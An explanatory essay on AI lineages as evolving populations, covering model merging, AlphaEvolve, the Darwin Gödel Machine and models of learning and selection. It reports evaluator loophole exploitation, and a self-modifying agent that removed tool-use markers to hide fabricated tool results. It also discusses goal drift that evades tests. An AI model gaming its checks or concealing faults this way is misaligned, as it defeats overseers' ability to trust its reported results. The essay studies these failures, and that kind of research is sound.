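Merging also works mainly between related models. *EvoPref* cites evidence that averaging helps when training leaves the models' weights close together, as it tends to when they start from the same weights. *Darwin Family* has to match the parents' blocks of weights by type, size and position before it can combine them. Merging therefore moves improvements between branches of one family more easily than between families, and it can't move them out of a company that keeps its weights private. Even on Hugging Face, where weights are public, Laufer and colleagues found merges to be much rarer than other kinds of descent. They suggest that if merging becomes popular, nearly all the site's models could become part of a single connected network.

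### Inheritance on Hugging Face

The family trees that Laufer and colleagues assembled offer a partial test of whether AI lineages inherit traits as asexual lineages do. If mutation is random, two models with the same parent should be less alike than a parent and its child. For example, if each new model differs from its parent in a random 15% of traits, it will share 85% of its traits with its parent but only about 72% with a sibling, because the sibling has its own changes.

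On Hugging Face, by contrast, Laufer and colleagues found that sibling models resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, judging by their published descriptions. The most likely reason is that developers who fine-tune the same model tend to change it in the same ways. Licences changed between parent and child in 15% of about 320,000 cases, and 84% of those changes followed a single ordering, mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. The label for a model's task changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes also followed a single ordering of tasks. Language support tended to narrow from many languages towards English only.

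If sister models keep arriving at the same change, no lineage has it exclusively, and a variable lineage's advantage would shrink even without copying. "Blind variation compared with design and testing" covers how far foresight explains the pattern.

The evidence is indirect because it comes from descriptions of the models, not from their abilities or goals. About 30% of derived models have description pages that mention automatic generation, so siblings may look alike partly because software filled in the same entries for them. Laufer and colleagues also left merges and adapters out of the comparison, so it doesn't measure how much passes between lineages by those routes. The record of descent is also incomplete. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face lack information about their ancestry.

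### What keeps an improvement in its lineage

Leading AI companies try to keep their improvements to themselves, and partly succeed. They keep their best models' weights on their own servers and leave many of their methods unpublished. A rival that sees only a model's answers can distill the model by training its own on those answers, but it cannot merge or fine-tune the original without the weights.

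Contracts are a weaker barrier. If the US agencies are right, terms of use that forbid training a competitor on a model's answers did not stop the six Chinese companies. Restrictions in the licences on public weights can also be lost. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derived model to pass on the same agreement, which restricts how people may use the model. But Laufer and colleagues found that when a derived model's licence differs from its parent's, it is most often one of two standard licences without such restrictions.

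Export rules limit what a rival can do with an improvement it already knows about. A company that cannot buy enough advanced chips may understand a training method but be unable to use it at full scale. Distillation weakens this barrier too, because Chinese developers can build on abilities their American rivals have already developed, as Reuters notes.

The weight file is the strongest link between an improvement and the looseness that produced it. In the family trees of *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, every fine-tuned model starts with all of its parent's weights. Further training may alter any of them, but at the start the model inherits a useful skill and a careless attitude to goals together, much as a dividing bacterium passes on its genes together. If a variable agent's developer publishes its weights, the cheapest way for other developers to get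 its skills may be to take the whole file. Sharing weights therefore tends to keep the improvement and the looseness together, while sharing methods tends to separate them.

Some links would survive any kind of copying. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose one, illustrated in a figure in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Animal breeders selected for traits such as milk yield that do not help an animal escape control, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may. If greater ability by itself made an agent's goals harder to keep fixed, every rival that acquired the ability would acquire the problem. That would be bad news for people who want faithful agents, but it would not be hitchhiking, and variable agents would gain no edge over rivals that had copied them. "Can an AI's abilities change while its goals stay fixed?"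 examines whether ability has this effect.

### What a head start is worth

Most improvements eventually reach other lineages, so the advantage of a variable lineage depends on how long it is the only one using them. The following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose a variable lineage finds one improvement at the start of each year, and each makes it grow 5% faster per month. Its faithful rivals find no improvements themselves but copy each one after six months, without letting their own goals vary. The variable lineage then grows faster than its rivals for six months of each year and at the same rate for the other six, so its average advantage is 2.5% per month. But varying its goals also slows its growth, for example because some versions fail and customers leave when the agent stops doing what they want. Variation is a net advantage only if it slows growth by less than 2.5% per month.

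More generally, if each improvement is worth s, the lineage finds r of them per month, and rivals take d months to copy one, then the average gain is

s · r · d,

which here is 0.05 · (1/12) · 6 = 0.025. Halving the delay halves the gain. With a delay of one month, variation has to cost less than about 0.4% per month to be worthwhile.

Suppose variation shrinks a lineage by 3% per month relative to its rivals. If the rivals can copy each improvement after six months, then after three years the variable lineage is about 0.8 times its starting size relative to them. If they can never copy, the first improvement keeps increasing the lineage's growth while the second and third add to it, and its relative size ends up about 11 times what it was at the start. This matches the result in bacteria, where a tendency to vary spreads despite its disadvantages because other lineages can't get the improvements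 it produces.

The example favours the variable lineage by assuming that rivals that copy themselves exactly never find an improvement first. But it may also understate the variable lineage's advantage, because a head start can bring customers, data or money that last after the rivals catch up.

The size of the improvement matters too. A lineage with a 5% monthly advantage and no costs needs almost eight years to grow from 1% of the market to half, so if rivals copy the improvement after six months, they end the advantage long before the lineage takes over. If the improvement instead doubled the lineage's size relative to its rivals every month, the lineage would hold 39% of the market by the time they copied it.

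## Blind variation compared with design and testing

Premise 3 holds that a lineage adapts only if its members inherit differences. That is true of bacteria adapting by mutation, where every change is tested in a living descendant. An AI developer, or an AI that designs its own successor, may be able to predict which changes will help and test them before deploying any.

### What makes variation blind

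Variation is blind if the chance that a variant arises does not depend on whether it would help. Esther and Joshua Lederberg demonstrated this in bacteria in 1952. They pressed a velvet pad onto a plate of colonies and stamped the same pattern onto several plates containing an antibiotic. Resistant colonies grew in the same spots on each plate, so the cells there must have been resistant before they were exposed to the drug.

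Variation can be blind and still biased, with some variants more likely than others. The *mutT* mutators that Chao and Cox used make one kind of letter change far more often than any other, but no more often when that change would be useful. The disease-causing bacteria with fast-mutating surface genes are an in-between case. Past selection has left the unstable stretches of DNA where change tends to help, but nothing in the cell predicts which change will help. Variation is directed when something predicts which variant will help and proposes it for that reason.

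One way to measure this is to divide the chance that a helpful variant arises by the chance that an unhelpful one does. This ratio averages 1 for blind variation, and good predictions raise it.

In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), the psychologist Donald Campbell extended the idea of blind variation well beyond biology. He argued that every real gain in knowledge comes from trying variants without knowing which will work and keeping those that do. A search could be systematic and still blind, like a radar beam that sweeps the whole sky. He held that when a search looks guided, the guidance came from earlier blind trials. Critics such as the psychologist Robert Sternberg replied that experts do not search this way, since their knowledge steers them towards promising ideas from the start. Dean Keith Simonton, who defended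 Campbell's theory for decades, came to treat blindness as a matter of degree.

Even if Campbell was right about where knowledge comes from, his account lends little support to premise 3. A language model's knowledge of programming may well go back to millions of failed attempts by human programmers, but an agent that uses that knowledge does not have to repeat them.

### From random changes to planned redesign

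Adding random numbers to a model's weights is blind variation. Gradient descent, the usual method of training, is not. It works out how the error on the training examples would change if each weight rose or fell slightly, then shifts all the weights together in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In a model with a million weights, a small random step usually changes the error only about a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it makes the error worse. (The factor is roughly one over the square root of the number of weights, so the gap widens in larger models.)

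A language model that proposes edits draws on what it has learned about code and on records of what went wrong last time. It can also propose a large change, such as a new search method, whereas gradient descent takes only small steps. A planned redesign goes furthest, because the designer can make several changes that are useless separately but work together. Boudry and Friederich expect AI to change partly through such leaps and wholesale replacements. They also distinguish directed variation from guided selection and consider guided selection more consequential, since an intelligent selector can shape a lineage even if its variants are random.

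Variation is always directed towards some target, and it can be blind with respect to everything else. Suppose training makes a coding agent better at handling large projects and, as a side effect, more eager to please its users. The training directed the change in skill, but the change in goals came without any prediction that it would help the agent compete, so it is as blind as a mutation. The target may also be wrong, a problem that comes up with Lo and Zhao's model in "Learning as a substitute for inherited variation".

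Foresight probably explains much of the resemblance Laufer and colleagues found between sibling models, since developers who see the same shortcoming in a model tend to fix it in the same way. But shared habits would also make siblings alike, so the resemblance is good evidence that the changes were not uniformly random and weaker evidence that the developers correctly judged what would help.

### Generating variants without being variable

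An agent or its developers can produce a thousand candidate successors, test them on isolated computers, delete 999 and adopt one. The adopted version passes on none of the failed changes. If the tests include a check on goals, they can also reject every candidate whose goals have changed, so the lineage keeps its original goals. Such a lineage produces many variants, but it does not vary in the sense assumed by the mutator argument.

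*The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity* (Stewart, 2019) describes a similar shift in human history. Evolution had searched by producing huge numbers of variant organisms, most of which failed. People began to try out actions in mental models before taking them. This "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead", a line Stewart takes from the philosopher Karl Popper.

The two ways of searching also differ in how long their burden lasts. The whole mutator population has a handicap of about 1% per generation for as long as the repair gene stays broken. An AI developer pays for a search once and can then copy the result almost for free. If a search costs $22,000 and the winning design runs in a million copies, the search adds about two cents to the cost of each copy.

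So adaptation needs variants, but they need not be descendants. If a lineage can test changes before adopting them, it can adapt without inherited differences, and that part of premise 3 fails. Two systems from 2025 show how much searching this way can achieve. One of them also shows where it becomes hard to keep candidates separate from descendants.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that improves computer programs. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate and gives it a score. The system then repeats four steps:

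1. It picks some of the better programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. Language models propose changed versions. A fast model supplies many ideas and a stronger one supplies fewer, better ones.
3. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
4. The new programs go into the database with their scores, and the next prompts draw on them.

Only the programs vary. The language models that propose the changes and the evaluator that scores them stay the same.

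One of the programs AlphaEvolve produced assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres and recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Another sped up an operation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it helped to build its own successors, and no step in that work changed their goals. In mathematics, it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method required. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of the 54 matrix sizes tried and improved on it for 14.

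In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and examined what made it work. They describe its mutations as "not random character flips" but edits that follow the logic of the parent program. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of language model samples, while its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions, although the two also differ in other ways. Better information helped a great deal on one geometry problem, where AlphaEvolve did poorly until the researchers told it that a much smaller construction was possible, without saying how to build it. It then immediately began finding such constructions and eventually matched the best known size.

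Some blind variation still helped. On an easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but cost less overall. Runs that used only the best models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a weaker one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's ideas, though worse on average, added variety. This variety was among candidates in a database, not among agents, so it doesn't support the argument from mutators. An agent that copies itself exactly could get the same benefit by consulting a worse model now and then.

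### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In AlphaEvolve, the system that searches is separate from the code it changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code, so the two are the same. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change instead.

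The experiment varied the program around the language model (its tools, its prompts and the order in which it worked) but never changed the model's weights. It began with one simple agent and ran for 80 rounds, each of which went as follows.

First, the system picks a parent from an archive of all earlier working agents. A parent that solves a share *a* of its test tasks and already has *n* working children gets the weight

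1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) · 1 / (1 + n).

Among agents with no children, one that solves 50% of tasks is therefore about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has nine children, it is only slightly more likely to be chosen than the weaker one that still has none, and the search moves to other branches.

Next, a separate language model reads the logs of the parent's failures and proposes one new feature, which the parent writes into a copy of its own code. The child then attempts ten programming tasks. The system discards the child if it can no longer edit code and otherwise adds it to the archive. Promising children go on to harder rounds of testing.

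The best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, solved 50.0% of its tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set of tasks. To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time. These results use the smaller sets of tasks from the search itself:

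| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Children still able to edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Parent is always the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% | not given |
| First agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

Without the archive, nearly all the progress disappeared. A bad edit became the starting point for everything after it, whereas the full system could go back to an older agent or follow a series of edits that lowered scores before raising them. The line leading to the best SWE-bench agent included two versions that scored below their parents.

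In the full system, 39 of 80 children could no longer do the task they were built for, even though language models had used the error logs to propose the changes. Rivals would soon outcompete a bacterial lineage that lost half its offspring each generation. Here the system could tolerate a very high failure rate because the children were tested in isolation, where failures only used some computing time.

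The fourth row of the table matters most for faithful agents. In that row, the unchanged original agent edited all the others, and the search still achieved about three-fifths of the full gain on both benchmarks. The rest of the gain came from letting improved agents do the editing. That does require inheritance, because each agent's skill at editing affects its children, but only changes in ability need to be inherited.

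Letting a candidate edit its own successor also weakens the isolation, because a fault in the candidate can influence the next version before anyone adopts either. Suppose an edit to the prompts made one agent prioritize its benchmark score over working code. It might then write that preference into all its children, and the archive would fill with descendants that share it. A developer who wants faithful successors would have to test every parent's goals as well as the final winner's. Using a trusted older agent as the editor avoids the problem but loses the other two-fifths of the gain.

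In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry considers the whole procedure a kind of breeding because people chose the benchmarks. The section "Who decides which AIs are copied, and where mutator conditions still hold" discusses this point.

### Later systems and AI's share of AI research

Several successors change who or what controls the search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by a measure of a whole clade, meaning an agent together with its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can remain a favoured parent if its descendants do well. This resembles second-order selection in bacteria, where a gene spreads through its effect on offspring. But the machine's designers directly reward the ability to produce good offspring, so a tendency to produce many random ones would gain nothing.

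In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a system called Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too. Such a system could improve that procedure or damage it. Damage would affect every later change, which makes it closer to a broken repair gene than anything in AlphaEvolve.

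The methods have also spread. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design its AI chips, and the next generation includes a circuit it proposed. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, a job that had previously taken people months.

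A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic tried to measure how much of its research AI now carries out. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI did. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but it did none of the work entirely alone.

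A company's own model made these ratings, and they cover only that company, so the exact share is uncertain, but the direction of change is clear enough. Anthropic has each new Claude model speed up the code that trains a small AI model, and the code must still pass fixed tests for correctness. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. As AI takes over more of the design of its successors, it is getting better at proposing changes that meet a stated target, which moves the process further from blind mutation.

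### When the tests miss harm

Foresight has limits, and a test catches only the faults it measures. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in its evaluators instead of solving the problem. For example, when an evaluator checked a condition at a limited number of points, the system found a solution that violated the condition between those points. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints they had to state before AlphaEvolve gave them valid solutions.

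Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine on a different fault. The agent's language model sometimes wrote out results for tools it had never run. The researchers detected this through markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it really used a tool. One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the code that recorded the markers. Another made real progress on the fault but scored 1.67, so choosing the highest scorer would have selected the agent that had hidden the fault.

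Some hypothetical numbers show how much damage a fairly good test can let through. Of 1,000 variants, suppose 1 is good, 300 are harmful and the other 699 make no difference. The test rejects all the neutral ones, passes the good one and wrongly passes 1% of the harmful ones. Four variants pass, and three of them are harmful. If *g* variants are good, *h* are harmful and the test passes a share *e* of the harmful ones, the harmful share of what gets through is

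e · h / (e · h + g).

A test that rejects 99% of harmful variants can therefore still approve more harmful variants than good ones, because harmful variants are so much more common. For less than half of the approved variants to be harmful, the test would have to approve fewer than 1 in 300 of the harmful ones.

A lineage that adopts all four changes accumulates a mutation load again. If the good change makes it grow 10% faster and each of the three harmful ones slows it by 2%, it still grows about 3.5% faster overall. Once the available improvements shrink to 5%, adopting one along with three such harmful changes makes it grow about 1% slower. The bacteria in Lenski's long-term experiment reached a similar point, after which lower mutation rates began to spread.

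Developers have remedies that bacteria lack. If directed variation raises the number of good variants from 1 to 20 per thousand, the harmful share of adopted changes falls from 75% to 13%. Adding a second, equally accurate test instead cuts the share from 75% to about 3% if the two tests miss different things. If they share blind spots and the second catches only half of the harmful changes that the first let through, 60% of the adopted changes are still harmful. A developer who discovers the harm later can also restore an archived version, while the LTEE population with the broken *mutT* gene never regained its original mutation rate.

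Changes in goals may be the hardest harm to catch. A changed goal may not lower any benchmark score, and customers might not notice it for a long time, so neither the developer's tests nor competition would remove it. An agent's goals could therefore drift by accident while its developers still believe it is faithful.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants faithful agents, but it does not give variable agents an advantage, because their developers' tests let through the same harmful changes. A variable lineage does save the expense of checking goals, and it keeps the good variants that a faulty check would reject. If the check wrongly rejects half of those variants, a faithful lineage has to generate and test twice as many candidates to find the same number of improvements. A search like the Darwin Gödel Machine's would then cost about $44,000 instead of $22,000. The saving could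 matter between rivals that are otherwise evenly matched, and it would grow if nearly every useful change in ability also changed an agent's goals.

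## Learning as a substitute for inherited variation

An agent can also adapt by learning, without producing a successor. Suppose a coding agent gets a job in a programming language that came out after its training. It reads the documentation, tries some commands, corrects its mistakes and finishes the job. This is learning within a lifetime, so the next copy, which starts from the same file, knows nothing about the language. If the developer fine-tunes the model on records of the job, later copies start out knowing the language. Biologists call this kind of inherited learning Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on what they acquire during life.

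A locked copy loses what it learns when its job ends, so it has to relearn the same things for every job. Any shift in its goals during the job disappears too. Inherited learning avoids the relearning but may pass on a changed goal along with the skill. If relearning the language costs 20 cents per job and fine-tuning costs $50,000 (both hypothetical), fine-tuning becomes cheaper after 250,000 jobs. Some agents also pass on knowledge through notes that later copies read, which leaves the weights unchanged. A developer can read and delete notes much more easily than knowledge stored in weights.

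### The Baldwin effect

Learning can affect what a population inherits even if offspring inherit nothing their parents learned. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, and biologists now call it the Baldwin effect. Individuals that can learn a useful behaviour survive. Among their descendants, selection favours those that need to learn less of it, until the behaviour becomes innate.

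*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) presented the first computer model of the effect. Each individual had 20 genes for 20 connections in a small neural network, and only one of about a million possible combinations of connections worked. A gene could set its connection correctly, set it wrongly or leave it open. Each individual tried up to 1,000 random settings of its open connections and stopped if it found the right one. The sooner it succeeded, the higher its fitness, which ranged from 1 if it never succeeded to 20 if it was born with the right combination.

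Without learning, an individual with 19 correct genes is no fitter than one with none, so selection cannot build up the correct genes gradually. With learning, a partly correct individual can gain fitness if its remaining genes are open. For example, an individual with ten correct genes and ten open ones has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding on each try and about a 62% chance of succeeding within 1,000 tries, which gives it an average fitness of about 7.9. One wrong gene makes success impossible, so selection removes wrong genes quickly. *How to Shift Bias* reports that the average fitness of the 1,000 individuals reached about 11.6 after 50 generations, compared with an expected 1 without learning.

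Hinton and Nowlan also reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. In *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) showed that it can. In their simulations, the right combination took over in 14 of 100 sexual populations that could not learn. In an infinitely large asexual population, which contains the right combination from the start, it would take over in about 15 generations.

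However, half of the genes in those 100 populations were correct at the start, so about one random individual in a million would have the right combination. If only a quarter were correct, it would be one in a trillion. With Hinton and Nowlan's original settings, *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) found that learning made the innate solution about a million times as likely to take over. Learning therefore helps most when the right combination is too rare to arise by chance, so the huge asexual populations where mutators do best need it least.

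### How learning weakens selection on inherited differences

The Baldwin effect often stops before a behaviour is fully innate. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, an individual with three connections left open to learning needs about eight tries to set them. Its fitness is about 19.85, less than 1% below the maximum, so selection for fixing those last connections genetically is very weak.

This matters for mutators because a broken repair gene spreads only as far as the improvement linked to it helps its carriers outcompete rivals. Suppose a mutation makes bacteria grow 10% faster, but rivals can get the same benefit by learning, which slows their growth by 1%. The mutation then gives its carriers an advantage of only about 1%, barely enough to offset the 1% handicap of the mutators in Lenski's long-term experiment.

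Other models show the same weakening. *Phenotypic Plasticity and Selection*, a review, describes simulations by the biologist Lauren Ancel of plasticity, the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits in different conditions. In most of the simulations, plasticity slowed evolution, and when plasticity itself reduced fitness only slightly, it protected poorly adapted types from selection. In *Model of Interaction between Learning and Evolution* (2014), strong learning kept the population from reaching the best genotype, and weaker learning largely removed the problem.

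*The forces at hand* (Le, 2026) extended Hinton and Nowlan's model to a changing world. In each generation, one of the 20 correct settings could flip. Learners could also use imperfect information about the settings of successful individuals from the previous generation. When they relied heavily on this information and a setting flipped in a quarter of all generations, about 99% of genes ended up open. Individuals then had almost no inherited differences, yet every population kept up with the changes.

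Populations that learned only by unaided guessing did far worse. When flips came once every 200 generations on average, only a quarter of these populations survived. In a constant environment, selection opposed open genes in all 132 runs. Premise 2, that conditions change, therefore supports the case for good learners at least as much as the case for mutators.

The model exaggerates the danger of fixed genes because it has no mutation, so a population that loses a setting it needs can never recover it. The successful populations also began with 80% of their genes open. Most populations that began with 20% open collapsed even at moderate rates of change, so the capacity to learn had to exist before conditions changed. Today's AI agents already have much of that capacity.

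### When inherited learning helps and when it misleads

Animals seldom inherit what their parents learned. One reason, according to Hinton and Nowlan, is that it is extremely hard to determine which genetic changes would make a learned skill innate, because genes affect behaviour only through development and learning. AI developers do not have this problem, because training changes the same weights they copy. Some bacteria also avoid it by inserting pieces of an attacking virus's DNA into their own genome, so their descendants inherit the protection.

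Inheriting what a parent learned can still harm offspring when the goal changes. In *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) evolved simulated soft-bodied robots for 100 generations. Each robot had 50 attempts to learn to control its body. Its offspring then started with either the controls the parent had learned or a slightly mutated version of the controls the parent was born with. On rough ground, inheriting learned controls worked better no matter how much the terrain changed between generations. But it worked worse when the goal switched between left and right every generation, because each robot inherited a habit of walking the wrong way.

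Inherited learning regained its advantage when the robots were given one more input, which showed the goal's direction. Over several generations, they learned to use this signal to walk either way. A language model is more like the robots with the signal, since it can usually tell from the job which programming language or tool it needs. But it may get no such signal when a familiar-looking job calls for something new. *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (2024) describes another robot experiment, in which inherited skills carried over well from difficult to easy terrain but less well the other way.

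In *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution*, Rivoire and Leibler (2013) derived the conditions under which each form of adaptation is beneficial. If the correlation between the conditions that parents and offspring face is below 1/3, the best amount of blind inherited variation in their model is zero, however large the fluctuations. At a correlation of 0.9, fairly small fluctuations make blind variation worthwhile, because descendants have time to benefit from it.

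Rivoire and Leibler then let individuals sense their surroundings. Inherited learning did better than learning within a lifetime when successive conditions were similar enough. So inherited learning works best under the same lasting conditions that favour blind variation. They held the amount of blind variation fixed in that comparison and ignored the drawbacks of learning, so the result does not establish that learning would make blind variation useless.

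### Lo and Zhao's comparison of selection, learning and search

Lo and Zhao compare how fast selection, inherited learning and deliberate search adapt a population after a change. They use the two-state model from "The argument in five premises", in which a lineage does best when the fraction f of its members taking the first action equals the probability p of the first state.

Lo and Zhao give a formula for the growth a lineage loses when f differs from p, which they call growth regret. In information theory, this quantity is called relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Near the optimum, regret is proportional to the square of the gap between f and p, so halving the gap cuts the regret to a quarter.

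They suppose that the best behaviour changes permanently. A few individuals already have the new best behaviour, and their descendants keep it. The rest start with the old best behaviour, and what happens to them depends on the mechanism:

- **Darwinian evolution.** They keep the old behaviour, and the population adapts only because the better-adapted lineage outgrows them.
- **Lamarckian evolution.** They also learn. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap and passes on the result.
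- **Agent-directed evolution.** They also search before learning. In each generation an agent produces n variants of its behaviour, an evaluator picks the one closest to the best behaviour, and learning continues from there.

Let Δ be the regret of the old behaviour after the change, which is also the adapted lineage's growth advantage per generation. Once that lineage is common, selection shrinks the others' share by a factor of e^(−Δ) per generation. The population's average gap shrinks by the same factor, so regret falls by a factor of e^(−2Δ). Learning multiplies the gap by 1 − λ and regret by (1 − λ)². The long-run rates at which regret falls are therefore 2Δ for selection and −2 log(1 − λ) for inherited learning. Learning is faster if 1 − λ is less than e^(−Δ), or

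λ > 1 − e^(−Δ).

If the best behaviour shifts from 0.5 to 0.6, then

Δ = 0.6 · log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020,

and learning only has to close about 2% of the gap per generation to have the higher long-run rate.

The difference in waiting time is much larger when the adapted type is rare. If it starts at one individual in a million, selection alone needs log(1,000,000)/Δ, or roughly 690 generations, to bring it to half the population, and about 800 to remove 99% of the regret. Learning with λ = 0.1 multiplies the regret by 0.9² each generation, so it removes 99% in about 22 generations. It works even if no adapted individual exists at the start, when selection alone would never succeed. Learning at only 1% per generation would take about 230 generations.

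In that last case, with no adapted individual at the start, all members of each generation inherit the same behaviour. The population adapts because the whole lineage changes together. Premise 3 therefore fails if it means that lineages need inherited differences among their members. However, learning can build up over generations only if each generation inherits something slightly different from the last.

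Search adds 2G to the learning rate. G is the average of −log(1 − ρU), where ρ is the largest share of the gap that one variant can close and U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. If ρ = 1, G equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, so adding variants can raise the rate without limit. If ρ = 0.5, one variant adds about 0.61 to the learning rate of 0.21 (with λ = 0.1), and more variants can never raise that addition above 1.39. A developer who wants to save money would stop well short of that limit. In Lo and Zhao's example, where each variant costs 5% as much as a generation of learning, the cheapest choice at ρ = 0.5 is five variants.

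They also simulated a shift from 0.4 to 0.6, with one adapted individual in 10,000 at the start, λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5:

| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Generations to remove 99% of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 2Δ | 145 |
| With inherited learning | −2 log(1 − λ) | 22 |
| With learning and one variant | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G | 6.2 |
| With learning and ten variants | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G | 3.9 |

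Selection does much better after a drastic change. If the best behaviour jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, selection on a type that starts at one in a million removes 99% of the regret in about 10 generations, while learning alone at λ = 0.1 takes about 24. Antibiotics cause changes of this kind. An AI lineage that learns slowly could likewise lose to a rival that already happened to have the right behaviour.

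### What the comparison leaves out

Lo and Zhao's model compares speeds of adaptation. It has no mutation, so it does not test a mutator against a lineage that copies itself accurately. A rough way to add a mutator is to assume that it starts with a hundred times as many adapted individuals, one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. After the shift from 0.5 to 0.6, selection would then need about 570 generations instead of 800 to remove 99% of the regret, while learning would still need 22. This estimate ignores the mutator's load.

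The model probably overstates the benefit of learning in other ways. In the model, learning never slows a lineage's growth, though in practice it takes computing power. Learning also closes the same fraction of the gap in every generation, while a real agent might run out of things it can learn from its experience.

In the model, learning changes how often individuals take an action. A coding agent can change how often it checks its work without changing its goal, so a faithful agent could use this kind of learning as long as training doesn't change its goals. "Can an AI's abilities change while its goals stay fixed?" examines whether training would change them.

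### Learning towards the wrong target

The results so far also assume that learning and search move in the right direction. In Lo and Zhao's Theorem 5, the evaluator instead rewards closeness to a wrong target, and learning moves towards that target too. Measured against the wrong target, the agent improves exactly as fast as before. But its true regret settles above zero, and producing more variants only gets it there sooner.

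Suppose the best behaviour moves from 0.5 to 0.6 but the evaluator rewards 0.55. At λ = 0.1, the agent comes very close to 0.55 within about 22 generations. This removes three-quarters of the original regret, but the remaining loss of about 0.5% per generation is permanent. A lineage with the best behaviour would have only that 0.5% advantage, so if it starts at one individual in a million, it needs about 2,700 generations to become half the population. If the evaluator rewards 0.58 instead, the lineage needs about 17,000 generations, because selection corrects smaller errors more slowly.

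The theorem assumes that some individuals behave correctly from the start. If every lineage trains against the same flawed test and none behaves correctly, selection has no correct behaviour to favour, but a variable lineage could produce it by chance. This advantage would often be too small to matter. If variation reduced fitness as much as it does for the mutators in Lenski's experiment, about 1% per generation, a variable lineage that found the right behaviour would still lose to rivals at 0.55. It would win only if the evaluator's target were below about 0.53, so that the rivals' training achieved less than a third of the change.

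The variable lineage would also have to stop varying once it found the right behaviour, or its descendants would drift away from that behaviour. In the theorem, the lineage that eventually corrects the population never changes its behaviour, so it is more like the exact copies in "When exact copies take over in a model of self-designing AI" than like a mutator.

Developers can correct a wrong target much faster than selection can. If they notice that an agent with excellent test scores does poorly in real use and fix the test, the lineage can learn the right behaviour in about 22 more generations. If nobody checks real results against the test, only selection can correct the error, and it works only if real results affect which agents people copy.

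## When exact copies take over in a model of self-designing AI

A lineage that keeps changing benefits only while it can find improvements. A mathematical model of self-designing AI from April 2026 includes locked copies, which produce only exact copies of themselves. When improvements run out, these copies eventually make up nearly the whole population if one condition holds.

### How the model works

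The model begins with a single AI program that designs its own successors. They design theirs in turn, so the possible programs form a branching tree. Each program has a fixed probability of producing each possible successor, and a good designer usually produces good successors. The model therefore sets no limit on how well directed variation can be.

Humans decide how much computing power each program gets. This determines the program's fitness, which is the number of offspring it leaves in the next generation. If a program has fitness 2 and produces design A with probability 0.9 and design B with probability 0.1, each unit of it becomes 1.8 units of A and 0.2 units of B. Parents do not survive into the next generation, so a program lasts only if its offspring include copies of it.

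Fitness need not rise in this set-up. If every successor were slightly worse than its designer, fitness would keep falling forever, however carefully people allocated the computing power.

### Growth of a whole line of descent

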